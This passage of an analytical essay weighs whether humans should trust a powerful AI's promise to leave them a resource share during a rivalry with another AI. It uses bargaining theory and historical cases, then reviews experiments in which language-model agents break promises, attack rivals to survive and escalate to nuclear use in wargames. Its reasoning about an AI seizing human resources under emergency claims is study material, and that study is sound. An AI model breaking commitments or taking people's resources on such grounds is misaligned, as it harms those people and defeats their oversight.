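People who care mainly about staying alive should be even more willing to lend their share. Suppose the AI always respects the survival floor if it wins, even when it fails to repay the loan, and survival makes up nine-tenths of what people hope to get from the promise. With h = 10% and k = 5, they should lend their share even if they are certain they will never be repaid, because the loan raises their chance of survival from 37% to 50%. With k = 1, they need a 47% chance of repayment instead of 95%.

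Keeping the share becomes more dangerous if the rival can seize it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short essay, argues that a defensive AI must use enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the resources it leaves unused. An unguarded human share is one such unused resource. If the rival takes the humans' tenth at the start of the conflict, the cooperative AI has a 27% chance of winning with k = 5, and lending is the better choice at any chance of repayment above 54%. The essay's rule may be too strict, though. A reader points out that a small projectile could easily wreck a giant laser in space, so a defender might need far fewer resources than the attacker.

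Humans have much less reason to lend when defenders have an advantage. If each unit of defence counts as much as three units of attack, the AI is already safe enough without a tenth of its resources, and with k = 5 humans should lend that tenth only if they are at least 99.7% sure of repayment. If the human share is half, they need to be at least 89% sure, compared with 6% when defenders have no advantage.

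Fast growth has the opposite effect. Under Forethought's formula, an AI that sets aside a tenth of its resources at the start has less than half its rival's resources by the time the rival has grown tenfold. If the conflict comes then, with k = 5 and no advantage for defenders, lending is better for humans if the chance of repayment is above about 5%. Since early machinery matters most in such a race, humans might lend machines and energy at the beginning and keep their claims to rock, provided someone can guard it.

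In all these cases, q includes the chance that humans have misjudged the AI. Christiano worries about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If the AI turns out to be a power maximiser, humans will have made it stronger by lending it their share. Even a trustworthy AI may find it hard to convince humans that it will repay them.

### A debt that may never fall due

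The calculation also assumes that the conflict ends. If Hanson is right that settlements can hold out indefinitely, each AI's holdings will eventually be secure, and the AI can then repay the human share. It might even be able to repay while it still has a rival. Once it has twice its rival's resources, returning a tenth lowers its chance of winning from 97% to 95% with k = 5. If defenders have a threefold advantage, it could also return a tenth at an acceptable risk while its rival is still its equal.

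Repayment could also start in some places before others. Machines near the Sun can do less and less for probes that left long ago, so an AI racing for distant galaxies could return the human share of the solar system while the race continued elsewhere. Shulman expects that support from behind the leading probes would eventually make almost no difference, since even guidance from large telescopes might speed them up by only a trillionth. But this works only if the AI has no dangerous rival closer to the solar system.

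A rivalry with a power maximiser might never end, because the maximiser would keep turning its resources into weapons. Distance would slow the conflict without ending it. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so an attacker there would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and any weapon it fired would take at least another 2.5 million years to arrive. Settlements that kept moving would be very hard to hit, but the AI might have to keep defending them for as long as the attacker existed.

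Even a small danger could delay repayment forever. Suppose a perfectly sincere AI expects to share its resources with humans for a million years once it has repaid them. Waiting another year would deprive humans of one year of sharing, but repaying now would raise the AI's chance of defeat this year by one in 100,000, and defeat would end the sharing for good. The extra risk amounts to an expected loss of ten years of sharing, so the AI waits. The following year it makes the same calculation and waits again. It repays only when the extra risk has fallen below about one in a million a year.

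The calculation counts only what humans stand to gain, so the AI isn't being selfish when it delays repayment. People who cared equally about all of the million years would agree with each delay, but those alive during the rivalry would spend their whole lives with nothing beyond the survival floor. A fixed date for repayment would prevent endless delay. But if the date came during a crisis, repaying on time could lead to the AI's defeat, and humans would already have given up the resources they might have used to enforce repayment.

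## Why humans may not believe a sincere promise

Whether humans should lend the AI their share depends on q, the chance that it will repay them, which so far they have had to guess. They face a similar guess if they keep the share, because the AI could take it anyway. Political scientists have long asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Often it is because one side has good reason to doubt the other's promise, even though neither is lying.

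### Why a deal usually beats a fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the now-standard bargaining model of war. Two sides divide resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance p of winning can expect p(1 − d) from war, and the other side (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d, so peace saves d, and any deal that gives each side some of that saving is better for both than war.

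Suppose humans would have a 40% chance of winning a war against an AI today, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot. War is then worth 32% of the pot to humans and 48% to the AI, so both prefer a deal to war if it gives humans between 32% and 52%.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed. If a conflict would leave humans with very little, they may accept a peaceful deal that is better than conflict but makes them worse off than they were before AI existed.

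In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AIs with roughly human-level power. The model is of little use for understanding much stronger AIs. A 40% chance of winning therefore applies to the years before superintelligence, when humans would also have to decide whether to accept an AI's promise.

Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If war destroys 20% of the pot, no deal is possible when humans rate their chances of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than the AI does. For example, humans who think they have a 60% chance want at least 48% of the pot, but an AI that puts their chance at 30% will give up at most 44%. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn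 from, and many people may be certain that a machine could never beat them.

Talking doesn't necessarily help. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't change their minds by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and that revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. A cooperative AI has a similar difficulty when a rival is watching. It could show humans its defences and war plans to prove that it needs what it has, but the rival might learn about them too.

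Better information can even make war more likely. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted and fought once it was fairly sure. Humans who found out exactly how fast an AI's power was growing might also become more willing to fight it.

### A promise made before a shift in power

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. Suppose, for example, that humans and the AI divide a new pot worth 1 in each of ten periods. Humans have a 40% chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 5% chance from the second period on. A war destroys 20% of every pot, and the winner keeps the rest.

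If humans fight now, they can expect 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2. If they don't, the AI can give them at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first period. After that, war is worth only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per period to them, so the AI can offer 0.04 and they have to accept it. Peace without a binding promise therefore gives them at most 1 + 9 × 0.04 = 1.36.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 3.2 | 4.8 |
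| Peace without a binding promise | at most 1.36 | at least 8.64 |
| Peace with a binding 35% share | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The commitment problem is that humans do better by fighting, although both sides would prefer the binding 35% share. This holds even if humans, rather than the AI, make all the later offers. They could then hold out for 0.24 per period, but their total of 3.16 would still be slightly less than they could expect from war.

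Humans in this example fight because of the terms they expect to face later, not because they expect the AI to attack them. In Fearon's words, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept." Fearon sees this motive in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914. German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to.

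Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more within one period than the two sides save by not fighting. A slower shift is therefore less dangerous. If the humans' chance of winning fell from 40% to 5% in nine equal steps, the AI could keep the peace without any promise by giving them larger shares early. They would get 60% of the first pot and gradually less until they got 4% of the last, for a total of 3.2 pots. Goldstein fears that AI progress will be less even, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AIs may speed up their own improvement. Giving up resources early is also especially risky for an AI with a rival, since a small early disadvantage can become very large if growth accelerates.

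A rising power can sometimes reassure a declining one by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others make gains too. An AI could similarly hand over some of its computers or agree to grow slowly. But if a rival doesn't do the same, these concessions also weaken the AI's defences.

The model assumes that the stronger side always takes what it can get, but a cooperative AI would not. After the power shift, it could give humans only 4% of each pot but would want to keep giving them 35%. If humans knew this, and there was no rival, they would have no reason to fight. But they can only estimate how likely the AI is to keep its promise. If it does, they get 3.5. If it gives them 35% once and 4% from then on, they get 0.71. Trusting it is better than war only if they are at least 89% sure it will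 keep its promise. If it promised half of every pot, they would need to be only 57% sure, but the larger share would make it harder for the AI to defend itself.

### When the share is itself a source of power

So far the pots have had no effect on who would win a war. Matter, energy and computing power clearly would affect this, since whoever gets more of them now can build more weapons or develop better designs later.

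In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad in a European war. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. Stalin may have been sincere about needing the islands for defence, but the Finns still had good reason to refuse, because the islands would have been just as useful against them.

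Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide territory that also determines their military strength. The states usually stay at peace, but the peace doesn't always protect the weaker side. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the side making the demands can take a little more in every period, always slightly too little to be worth a war.

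Suppose humans hold 35%, value each period at 90% of the one before, and would lose the equivalent of two whole pots in a war. By Fearon's formula, the AI can then take two percentage points per period without ever giving humans a reason to fight, and after eighteen periods they have nothing left.

How much the division shifts depends on the decisiveness k. If k is below 1, the two sides move towards a roughly even division from almost any starting point, but if k is above 1, the side that starts with clearly less gradually loses almost everything. In a decisive conflict, humans therefore have reason to object even to a small taking, which also gives the AI more power to demand the next one.

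Open war is more likely when a single concession greatly changes a side's chance of winning. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting is certain only when a small transfer raises one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A few more asteroids would hardly do that, but enough computing power to discover a new kind of weapon might. Humans should therefore be more reluctant to give up computers than asteroids, even if the AI says it needs both for the same defence.

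### Insincerity, defeat and emergency

When there is a rival, a promise can fail in three ways. The AI may never have meant to keep it. The AI may be sincere but lose to the rival. Or it may be sincere, decide it faces an emergency, and take the human share to survive.

Humans could in principle check that a promise is sincere by learning to read the AI's goals, but those goals might later change. Mohseni models a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread and displace the others. In this model, aligned AIs last only while someone reliably punishes the misaligned ones, for example by shutting them down or refusing to trade with them. A rivalry between superintelligences could make such punishment difficult, because the variants that keep more may also be the ones that defend themselves best.

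Even if humans knew the AI's goals perfectly, a rival could still defeat it. A long stalemate might not be safe either, because deterrence uses up resources every year. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In Powell's model of this problem, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy less than they spend on arms. In the arms race described earlier, the cooperative AI and its rival spent 95% of their combined resources, so one of them might well prefer even a terrible war to continuing the arms race forever.

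An emergency could lead even a well-meaning AI to break its promise. In Mohseni's model, an AI weighs human welfare against output for its own goal, and the weight on humans has to approach 100% as the AI grows more capable, because it can do more with each unit of resources. In the simplest case, where the AI chooses the division itself, a tenfold rise in its capability relative to what humans can do with the same resources raises the necessary weight from 73% to 96%. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs. The argument assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. It doesn't apply to an AI with modest wants in peacetime, but it does apply if a rival gives that AI an open-ended use for resources.

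The promise holds only if three conditions are met. Suppose humans are 96% sure of each: that the AI is sincere, that a sincere AI will not lose, and that it will not find an emergency. The chance that the promise holds is then 88%, slightly below the 89% they need to prefer trust to war in the ten-period example.

An AI that would never touch the human share is more likely to lose to a rival. If humans insisted on an unbreakable promise, they would reduce the risk of the AI taking their share in an emergency but increase the risk of its defeat.

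Although a rival gives humans less reason to believe the promise, it can make accepting the promise a better choice, because attacking the cooperative AI becomes more dangerous. If humans win, they have to face the rival without the AI's help. Suppose they would have only a 50% chance of keeping their winnings after the first period. Fighting now is then worth 1.76 to them instead of 3.2, and they do better to trust the AI if they are at least 38% sure it will keep its promise.

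### Plans that are best only in advance

Economists have a general explanation for why sincere people abandon good plans. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain. Its best policy is to announce that it will never build dams there. But once people have built houses there, its best policy is to protect those houses. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Such a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best in advance but not after others have acted.

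An AI's promise has the same structure. In the ten-period example, a binding promise to leave humans 35% gives the AI 6.5, compared with 4.8 from war. But once humans have passed up their chance to fight, the AI can take 96% of each later pot instead of 65%, for a total of 9.29. Humans foresee that it will be free to do this, so they fight, and the AI gets only 4.8. It would do better if it could make itself unable to break the promise.

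The problem can arise without greed. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should follow rules, though not because "they are stupid or evil". The trouble comes from choosing whatever is best at each moment. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls this the more surprising part of their result, since it is easy to see why people complain about a greedy despot or a society with conflicting goals. So even a cooperative AI that always did what was best for humans in the circumstances could disappoint them.

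If humans expected the AI to take their share, it would be worth less to them even if the AI never took any of it. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies in the 1970s were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Humans who expect the AI to requisition their asteroids in the next crisis would likewise have little reason to build anything on them. They might also hide resources from the AI or put them into forms that it can't use.

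The usual advice is to follow a rule, but a rival may well attack because the AI has promised not to use a tenth of its resources. The flood plain example doesn't have this problem, since a government's promise not to build dams doesn't make the river rise. The risk of attack gives the AI a good reason to want an exception.

### The emergency exception

An AI might promise humans their share unless it needs the share to survive. This exception doesn't have to make the promise meaningless. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances if it does so in advance. For example, "The AI may use half the human share for five years if its rival's forces grow to twice its own" is still a rule, while "The AI may use the share when necessary" lets the AI decide when the exception applies and how much to take. But a precise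 rule probably wouldn't cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, which could be the most dangerous.

Humans would also struggle to check whether an emergency is real. The evidence would come from the AI's own sensors, and interpreting it would require a superintelligence's understanding of weapons. The AI might have to keep some of it secret, because publishing it would show the rival what the AI can and can't detect. The rival could also fake an attack, hoping that the AI would break its promise and lose the humans' support.

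Most emergencies could be false alarms even if the AI is honest. In the earlier case of an equal rival and a human share of a tenth, taking the share raises the AI's chance of winning from 37% to 50% with k = 5. Suppose the AI would share with humans for a thousand years after a victory. If war comes, the extra 13 percentage points give humans about 130 more expected years of sharing, while taking the share for a year deprives them of one. An AI that cares only about humans should therefore take the share whenever the chance of war this year exceeds about 0.8%. If it acts at that level of danger, more than 99 out of 100 emergencies will pass without a war.

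To humans, a sincere AI that declares an emergency looks much like one that invents excuses. Suppose humans begin 90% sure that their AI is sincere, and believe that a sincere AI would declare an emergency in 3% of years and an insincere one in 30%. After a single declared emergency, they should be only 47% sure. A patient insincere AI could also declare emergencies in just 3% of years, as a sincere one would, and humans could then learn nothing about its sincerity from its record.

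Small takings also add up. If the chance of an emergency is 3% a year, humans can expect about three in a century. If the AI takes a fifth of what they have left each time, and hasn't returned it when the next emergency begins, they end the century with about half their share. Each taking may be justified and too small to fight over, like the slices of territory in Fearon's model.

A complete ban on touching the humans' share has an advantage over any percentage limit because it draws an obvious line, whereas a fifth is no more natural a limit than a quarter. Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are obvious lines, such as a shoreline or a ban on poison gas, where enemies can stop without negotiating. But Schelling also thought that such limits work best when both sides can answer a violation in kind, and Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs are similar enough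 for this. If an AI requisitioned the humans' asteroids, for example, they probably couldn't requisition its asteroids in return.

### How distrust makes the danger worse

Humans who doubt the promise will probably act while they still can. They could restrict the AI, attack it, or build another one.

Restrictions are safest for humans when they apply to every AI. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, but a cap on the cooperative AI alone would help its rival. If the cooperative AI has already left humans a tenth, and humans keep it from using a fifth of the rest, its chance of winning with k = 5 drops from 37% to 16%, which gives it even more reason to declare an emergency.

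An off-switch raises a similar problem. Goldstein notes that an agreement to install one is an agreement about power, which makes compromise unusually difficult. A cooperative AI might accept a switch that only humans could use, but a rival could steal the switch or threaten people until they pressed it.

Building more AIs as insurance means relying on more promises. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being insincere, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is insincere is 41%. The cooperative AI would have to prepare for that possibility, and humans would see it arming against the machines they had built to protect themselves.

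The danger of an attack depends partly on what each side expects. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace is possible if both sides expect it. But an AI that expects an attack has more to gain from fighting, and if it does better by fighting whatever humans do, conflict is the only equilibrium. The model is simple, and a cooperative AI would presumably hide or scatter copies of itself rather than fight humans, but people who already feared it would still find that very suspicious.

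Humans can't safely trust an AI's promise blindly, because an insincere AI would benefit from that trust. Some precautions, such as studying the AI's goals, don't harm a sincere AI's defences. Precautions are dangerous mainly when they weaken a sincere AI against its rival or make it expect an attack.

### Why the AI might keep its word anyway

An AI may value keeping its word for its own sake. In the ten-period example, the AI gains 0.31 of a pot in each later period by breaking its promise. If it values keeping its word more than that, it will keep giving humans their share however power shifts. Many people keep promises to those who could never punish them, so the motive is not strange. But it would still be hard to convince humans that the AI has this motive and that the motive would remain strong enough in an emergency.

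Concern for its reputation could also give the AI a reason to keep its promise, but humans alone may be unable to provide that incentive. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheat loses future business, but Fearon points out that this fails when cheating can eliminate the victim for good. Two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace still can't safely turn their backs on each other. Similarly, if the AI ruined humans, they could no longer punish it by refusing to deal with it again.

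Other AIs can give the cooperative AI a reason to keep its promise. Suppose that the third AI from the earlier trade example, with its 0.2 units, supports the cooperative AI because it keeps its promise to leave humans a tenth. Together they have 1.1 units against the rival's 1.0, which gives them a 62% chance of winning with k = 5. If the cooperative AI takes the human share and its partner leaves, it has 1.0 units and an even chance. If the partner joins the rival, the cooperative AI's chance falls to 29%. Breaking the promise would then make it less safe, because it needs its partner's help against the rival.

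States have made great sacrifices to protect their reputations. Fearon notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to do so. But the reputation at stake was for being willing to fight, and concern for that kind of reputation could just as easily lead an AI to put its defences ahead of humans' share.

A partner might also excuse the AI for breaking its promise in an emergency, or assume that it treats weak humans differently from other AIs. But a promise to humans could be an unusually good test of character because they can't punish the AI for breaking it. An AI that keeps its promises even to them is likely to keep its promises to a partner who can retaliate.

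Humans may not need to be completely convinced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this would be very hard if the adversaries were confident that America would gain such an advantage and abuse it. It is more realistic, the paper argues, that they would be unsure, and then modest reassurance could be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Humans facing a cooperative AI would probably be unsure too. In the ten-period example, they need to be 89% sure of the promise when there is no rival, but only 38% sure when they would have to face a rival alone after winning.

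An AI's concern for its reputation protects humans only while it still needs partners. Once it has defeated its last dangerous rival, it no longer needs them, and humans depend entirely on how much it values keeping its word. By then it would also have no military use for humans' share, so a sincere AI would no longer have a reason to withhold it.

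## Evidence from treaties and from AI agents in simulated conflicts

The calculations so far have assumed a probability that an AI keeps its promise. No superintelligence has made such a promise, so nobody can measure how often one would keep it. But states have made many promises that became hard to keep in wartime, and researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents keep their word in games and simulated crises.

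### How often allies keep their promises in war

An alliance is a promise about what a state will do if war comes. Early studies suggested that states' allies joined them in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what states did with the specific terms of their treaties and found that they kept their promises 74.5% of the time. Many of the treaties applied only to a war against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many did not oblige the ally to fight at all.

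The lower figure measures how often help came, and the higher one measures how often allies did what they had agreed to do. Humans should care about both. Suppose an AI promises them a tenth of its resources except in an emergency, and then takes the tenth in every emergency. It has kept its promise 100% of the time, but humans lose their share whenever a rival becomes dangerous.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, updated the data and extended them to 1816–2003. They found that states kept only 50% of their commitments. States were much less reliable after the Second World War than before it, so adding the later decades probably explains much of the difference.

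A difference of this size could change whether humans should lend the AI their share. By the earlier calculation for two equal AIs with k = 5, lending a share of a tenth makes sense only if the chance of repayment is above 74%. An AI that repaid 74.5% of the time would barely qualify, and one that repaid half the time would not. If the share is a fifth, the threshold is 49% and both would qualify. An AI could be more or less reliable than an average state, but an ordinary record of keeping promises could be too weak to justify a loan.

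Wartime figures probably make alliances look less reliable than they are. An attacker that expects its victim's allies to fight may decide not to attack, so the most convincing alliances are seldom tested. Deterrence would do less to keep the fair-share promise from being tested, because an AI could take the human share to prepare for a war that never happens.

Nieman and Gibler, writing for the IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, report that strategic circumstances and opportunities to back out explain a state's reliability better than its domestic institutions do. If AIs are similar, humans should examine what an AI stands to lose by keeping its promise. But a new government may dislike its predecessor's treaties, while an AI with stable goals would still want what it wanted when it made the promise. An ally also has to send help, whereas a cooperative AI only has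 to leave the humans' share alone.

### Treaties between a strong side and a weak one

Allies usually have something to offer each other, but humans may have little that a superintelligence needs. The treaties between the United States and Native American nations are a closer parallel in this respect, because the United States grew far stronger while the two sides were still making agreements.

*U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (Spirling, 2012) used computer analysis to compare the wording of almost 600 agreements between the United States and American Indian nations, beginning after the Revolutionary War. The agreements differed mainly in how harshly they required the nations to give up land and resources. The terms became harsher over the nineteenth century as American economic and military power grew. In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with the nations,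 but this had little effect on how harsh later agreements were.

Models of bargaining under a power shift predict this pattern, since each new agreement reflects the balance of power when the two sides sign it. A promise can therefore lose its value without anyone openly breaking it, if the weaker side has to keep signing worse agreements. Spirling's evidence covers the treaties' terms, but not how often the United States obeyed them. The United States also wanted much of the land for settlers rather than for defence against a rival, so the case is better evidence about the danger of unequal power than about the danger of emergencies.

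### Britain and the Danish fleet

In 1807 Britain seized the navy of Denmark–Norway, which was trying to stay neutral in the war between Britain and Napoleon's France. British ministers worried that Napoleon would make Denmark close the Baltic, where Britain got materials for its own navy, and would use the large Danish fleet against Britain.

Britain first asked to borrow Denmark's fleet and return it after the war. In exchange it offered an alliance, the protection of 21 British warships, and money for Danish troops. Napoleon meanwhile threatened to invade Holstein, on Denmark's southern border, unless Denmark prepared to fight Britain. The Danes refused to join either side. British forces then besieged Copenhagen and bombarded it from 2 to 5 September, killing about 195 civilians and burning over a thousand buildings. Denmark surrendered its navy, including 18 ships of the line, the largest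 warships of the period.

Britain did not give the ships back after making peace with Denmark in January 1814. It sold captured brigs later that year and in 1815, and broke up the ship of the line *Norge* in 1817. Strictly speaking, this did not break the promise, because Britain had offered to return the fleet as part of an alliance that Denmark rejected. Humans who refused to lend an AI their share could likewise lose it and have no agreement entitling them to repayment.

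The ships were of little use to Britain. Of the fifteen ships of the line that reached British ports, only four saw active service. Keeping them from Napoleon mattered more. A cooperative AI could reason similarly. In the earlier example with k = 5, its chance of winning drops from 37% to 27% if the rival captures the humans' tenth, so it has a motive to destroy that tenth even if it can't use it. The Danish commander had orders to burn the fleet but did not. If he had, Britain would still have achieved most of its aim. Humans therefore can't count on deterring an AI by threatening to destroy their own share, because destruction may be good enough for the AI.

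Outsiders also had difficulty judging whether the emergency was real. On the night of 21 July, the Foreign Secretary, George Canning, received a report that Napoleon had proposed a naval league against Britain that would include Denmark. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, argued that "it would be madness, it would be idiotic" to wait for an openly hostile act. But three days before the report arrived, the cabinet had already decided to send an envoy to obtain the fleet. The government later refused to name a source for its claims, saying that this would endanger lives. Parliament rejected a motion of censure by 224 votes to 64.

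The attack also led Denmark to ally with France and fight Britain until 1814. We can't infer from one case how often powers seize neutral assets, and Britain had not promised in advance to leave the fleet alone. But the case shows that a government can seize a weaker party's assets in the name of self-defence, on evidence that few people can check, and not return them when the danger has passed.

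### Promises in games between AI agents

Researchers can run the same situation hundreds of times with AI agents, which they can't do with history. In the simplest experiments, a language model announces what it will do in a game and then chooses its move in private.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six such games. In one, diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. With five diners, everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. But whoever switches to the expensive dish gains, because the others pay most of the extra cost. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had promised, then asked what it would really do.

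On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke promises 73% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

The experiment probably exaggerates how untrustworthy the models are, because they had not chosen the promises themselves and were instructed to maximise their payout. People who bluff at poker don't necessarily break their word elsewhere. But most models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise. An AI could therefore take the human share without planning to deceive anyone, because it had stopped considering the promise.

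In a second paper, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, and after each round they saw who had kept their word. The agents were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 trials of each. In groups of identical agents, Claude broke none of its promises in one game and 62% in another, while Llama broke between 10% and 99%, depending on the game. The models' honesty varied so much between games that a good record in one setting is weak evidence of how they will behave in another.

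Where agents broke the most promises, more than 90% of the breaches matched a private plan that the agent had written before it made the promise. This seems to conflict with the lack of awareness in the first paper, but the instructions were different. The second experiment's instructions asked each agent to write down privately what it would do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that its actions and statements could differ.

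Repeated play made some agents more honest. In all-Claude groups, every agent broke its promise in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% did in the second round and 12% to 28% did in later ones. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they became more honest but no more cooperative. At first, both promised to order cheap dishes and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, both were announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their stated trust in each other rose, but each still earned 2 points a round instead of 3. An AI trying to protect its reputation could likewise become more honest by promising humans less.

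Trusting agents did badly. When a single Llama played with four Claudes, it tended to order the cheap dish when they said they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama averaged 0.02 points a round and each Claude averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Llama lost because it acted on promises the Claudes did not keep, not because the rules of the game put it in a weaker position.

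### What happens when someone tells the agents to keep their word

A promise to order a cheap dish is much simpler than a promise to leave humans a share of the solar system. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann, et al., 2026) tests somewhat richer agreements. Two agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

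The agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They kept doing so when the contracts became easier to fulfil, so hardship doesn't explain it. When the researchers told them not to break contracts, or gave them institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

This is the most encouraging result for a fair-share promise, since it suggests that much of the promise-breaking comes from what the agents think their task is. Such instructions still have limits. Even at the best rate, a 2.8% chance of breaking its promise in each crisis, an AI would have about an even chance of keeping it through 25 separate crises. A superintelligence that no longer took instructions from humans would also need its own motive to keep the promise.

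Unless the researchers prompted them, the agents seldom included terms for what should happen if something went wrong. In one very uncertain environment, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. An AI and humans negotiating a precise emergency exception would need to do much better, although a superintelligence presumably could.

### Agents that compete to survive

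The worst outcome in these games is a low score, but in *Sugarscape*-style simulations, named after an older computer model of a simple society, agents have to gather resources to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) includes a trial in which two agents share a world with no resources left to gather, and only one can last long enough to have a chance of receiving supplies from outside.

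GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its resources in 83.3% of trials, even though sharing could shorten its own survival. These are old models, and the differences between them are too large to support a general claim about how AIs behave when resources run out. The results suggest that training can produce both agents that kill and agents that share under extreme pressure.

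### Simulated nuclear crises

Wargames between AI agents resemble a rivalry between superintelligences more closely than treaties do. In studies from 2024, most models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. More recent experiments record what the agents say they will do as well as what they do.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only afterward. Some games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the rest could run for up to 40.

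| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Used nuclear weapons, share of games | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude did what it had announced much less often as the stakes rose, which its average does not show. For the mildest actions, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. For actions in the middle of the scale, which included nuclear threats, it did so 27% of the time, and it usually did something more aggressive than it had said. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. Humans who tested an AI's honesty only in small matters could also misjudge how it would act when the stakes were high.

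GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it had a deadline. On a scale where 450 stands for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It often escalated sharply before time ran out, though without a deadline it tended to hold back even while it was losing. An AI that respected the human share through years of slow decline might similarly take it if it believed its last chance to avoid defeat was approaching.

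Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence. The games without deadlines had less desperate stories, so the models may have been responding to the stakes as much as to the deadlines.

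No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to its opponent. The scoring encouraged this, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would invite further challenges. A model following the instructions had little reason to concede. The experiment is better evidence that these models will escalate when escalation wins than that they can't compromise.

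Accidents added to the escalation. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Accidents pushed GPT-5.2 there twice after it had chosen less extreme actions, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. A cooperative AI could similarly mistake a rival's malfunction for the start of an attack and declare an emergency.

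### How much the wording matters

Models appear less aggressive when they answer single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and recommended actually using them in less than 2%.

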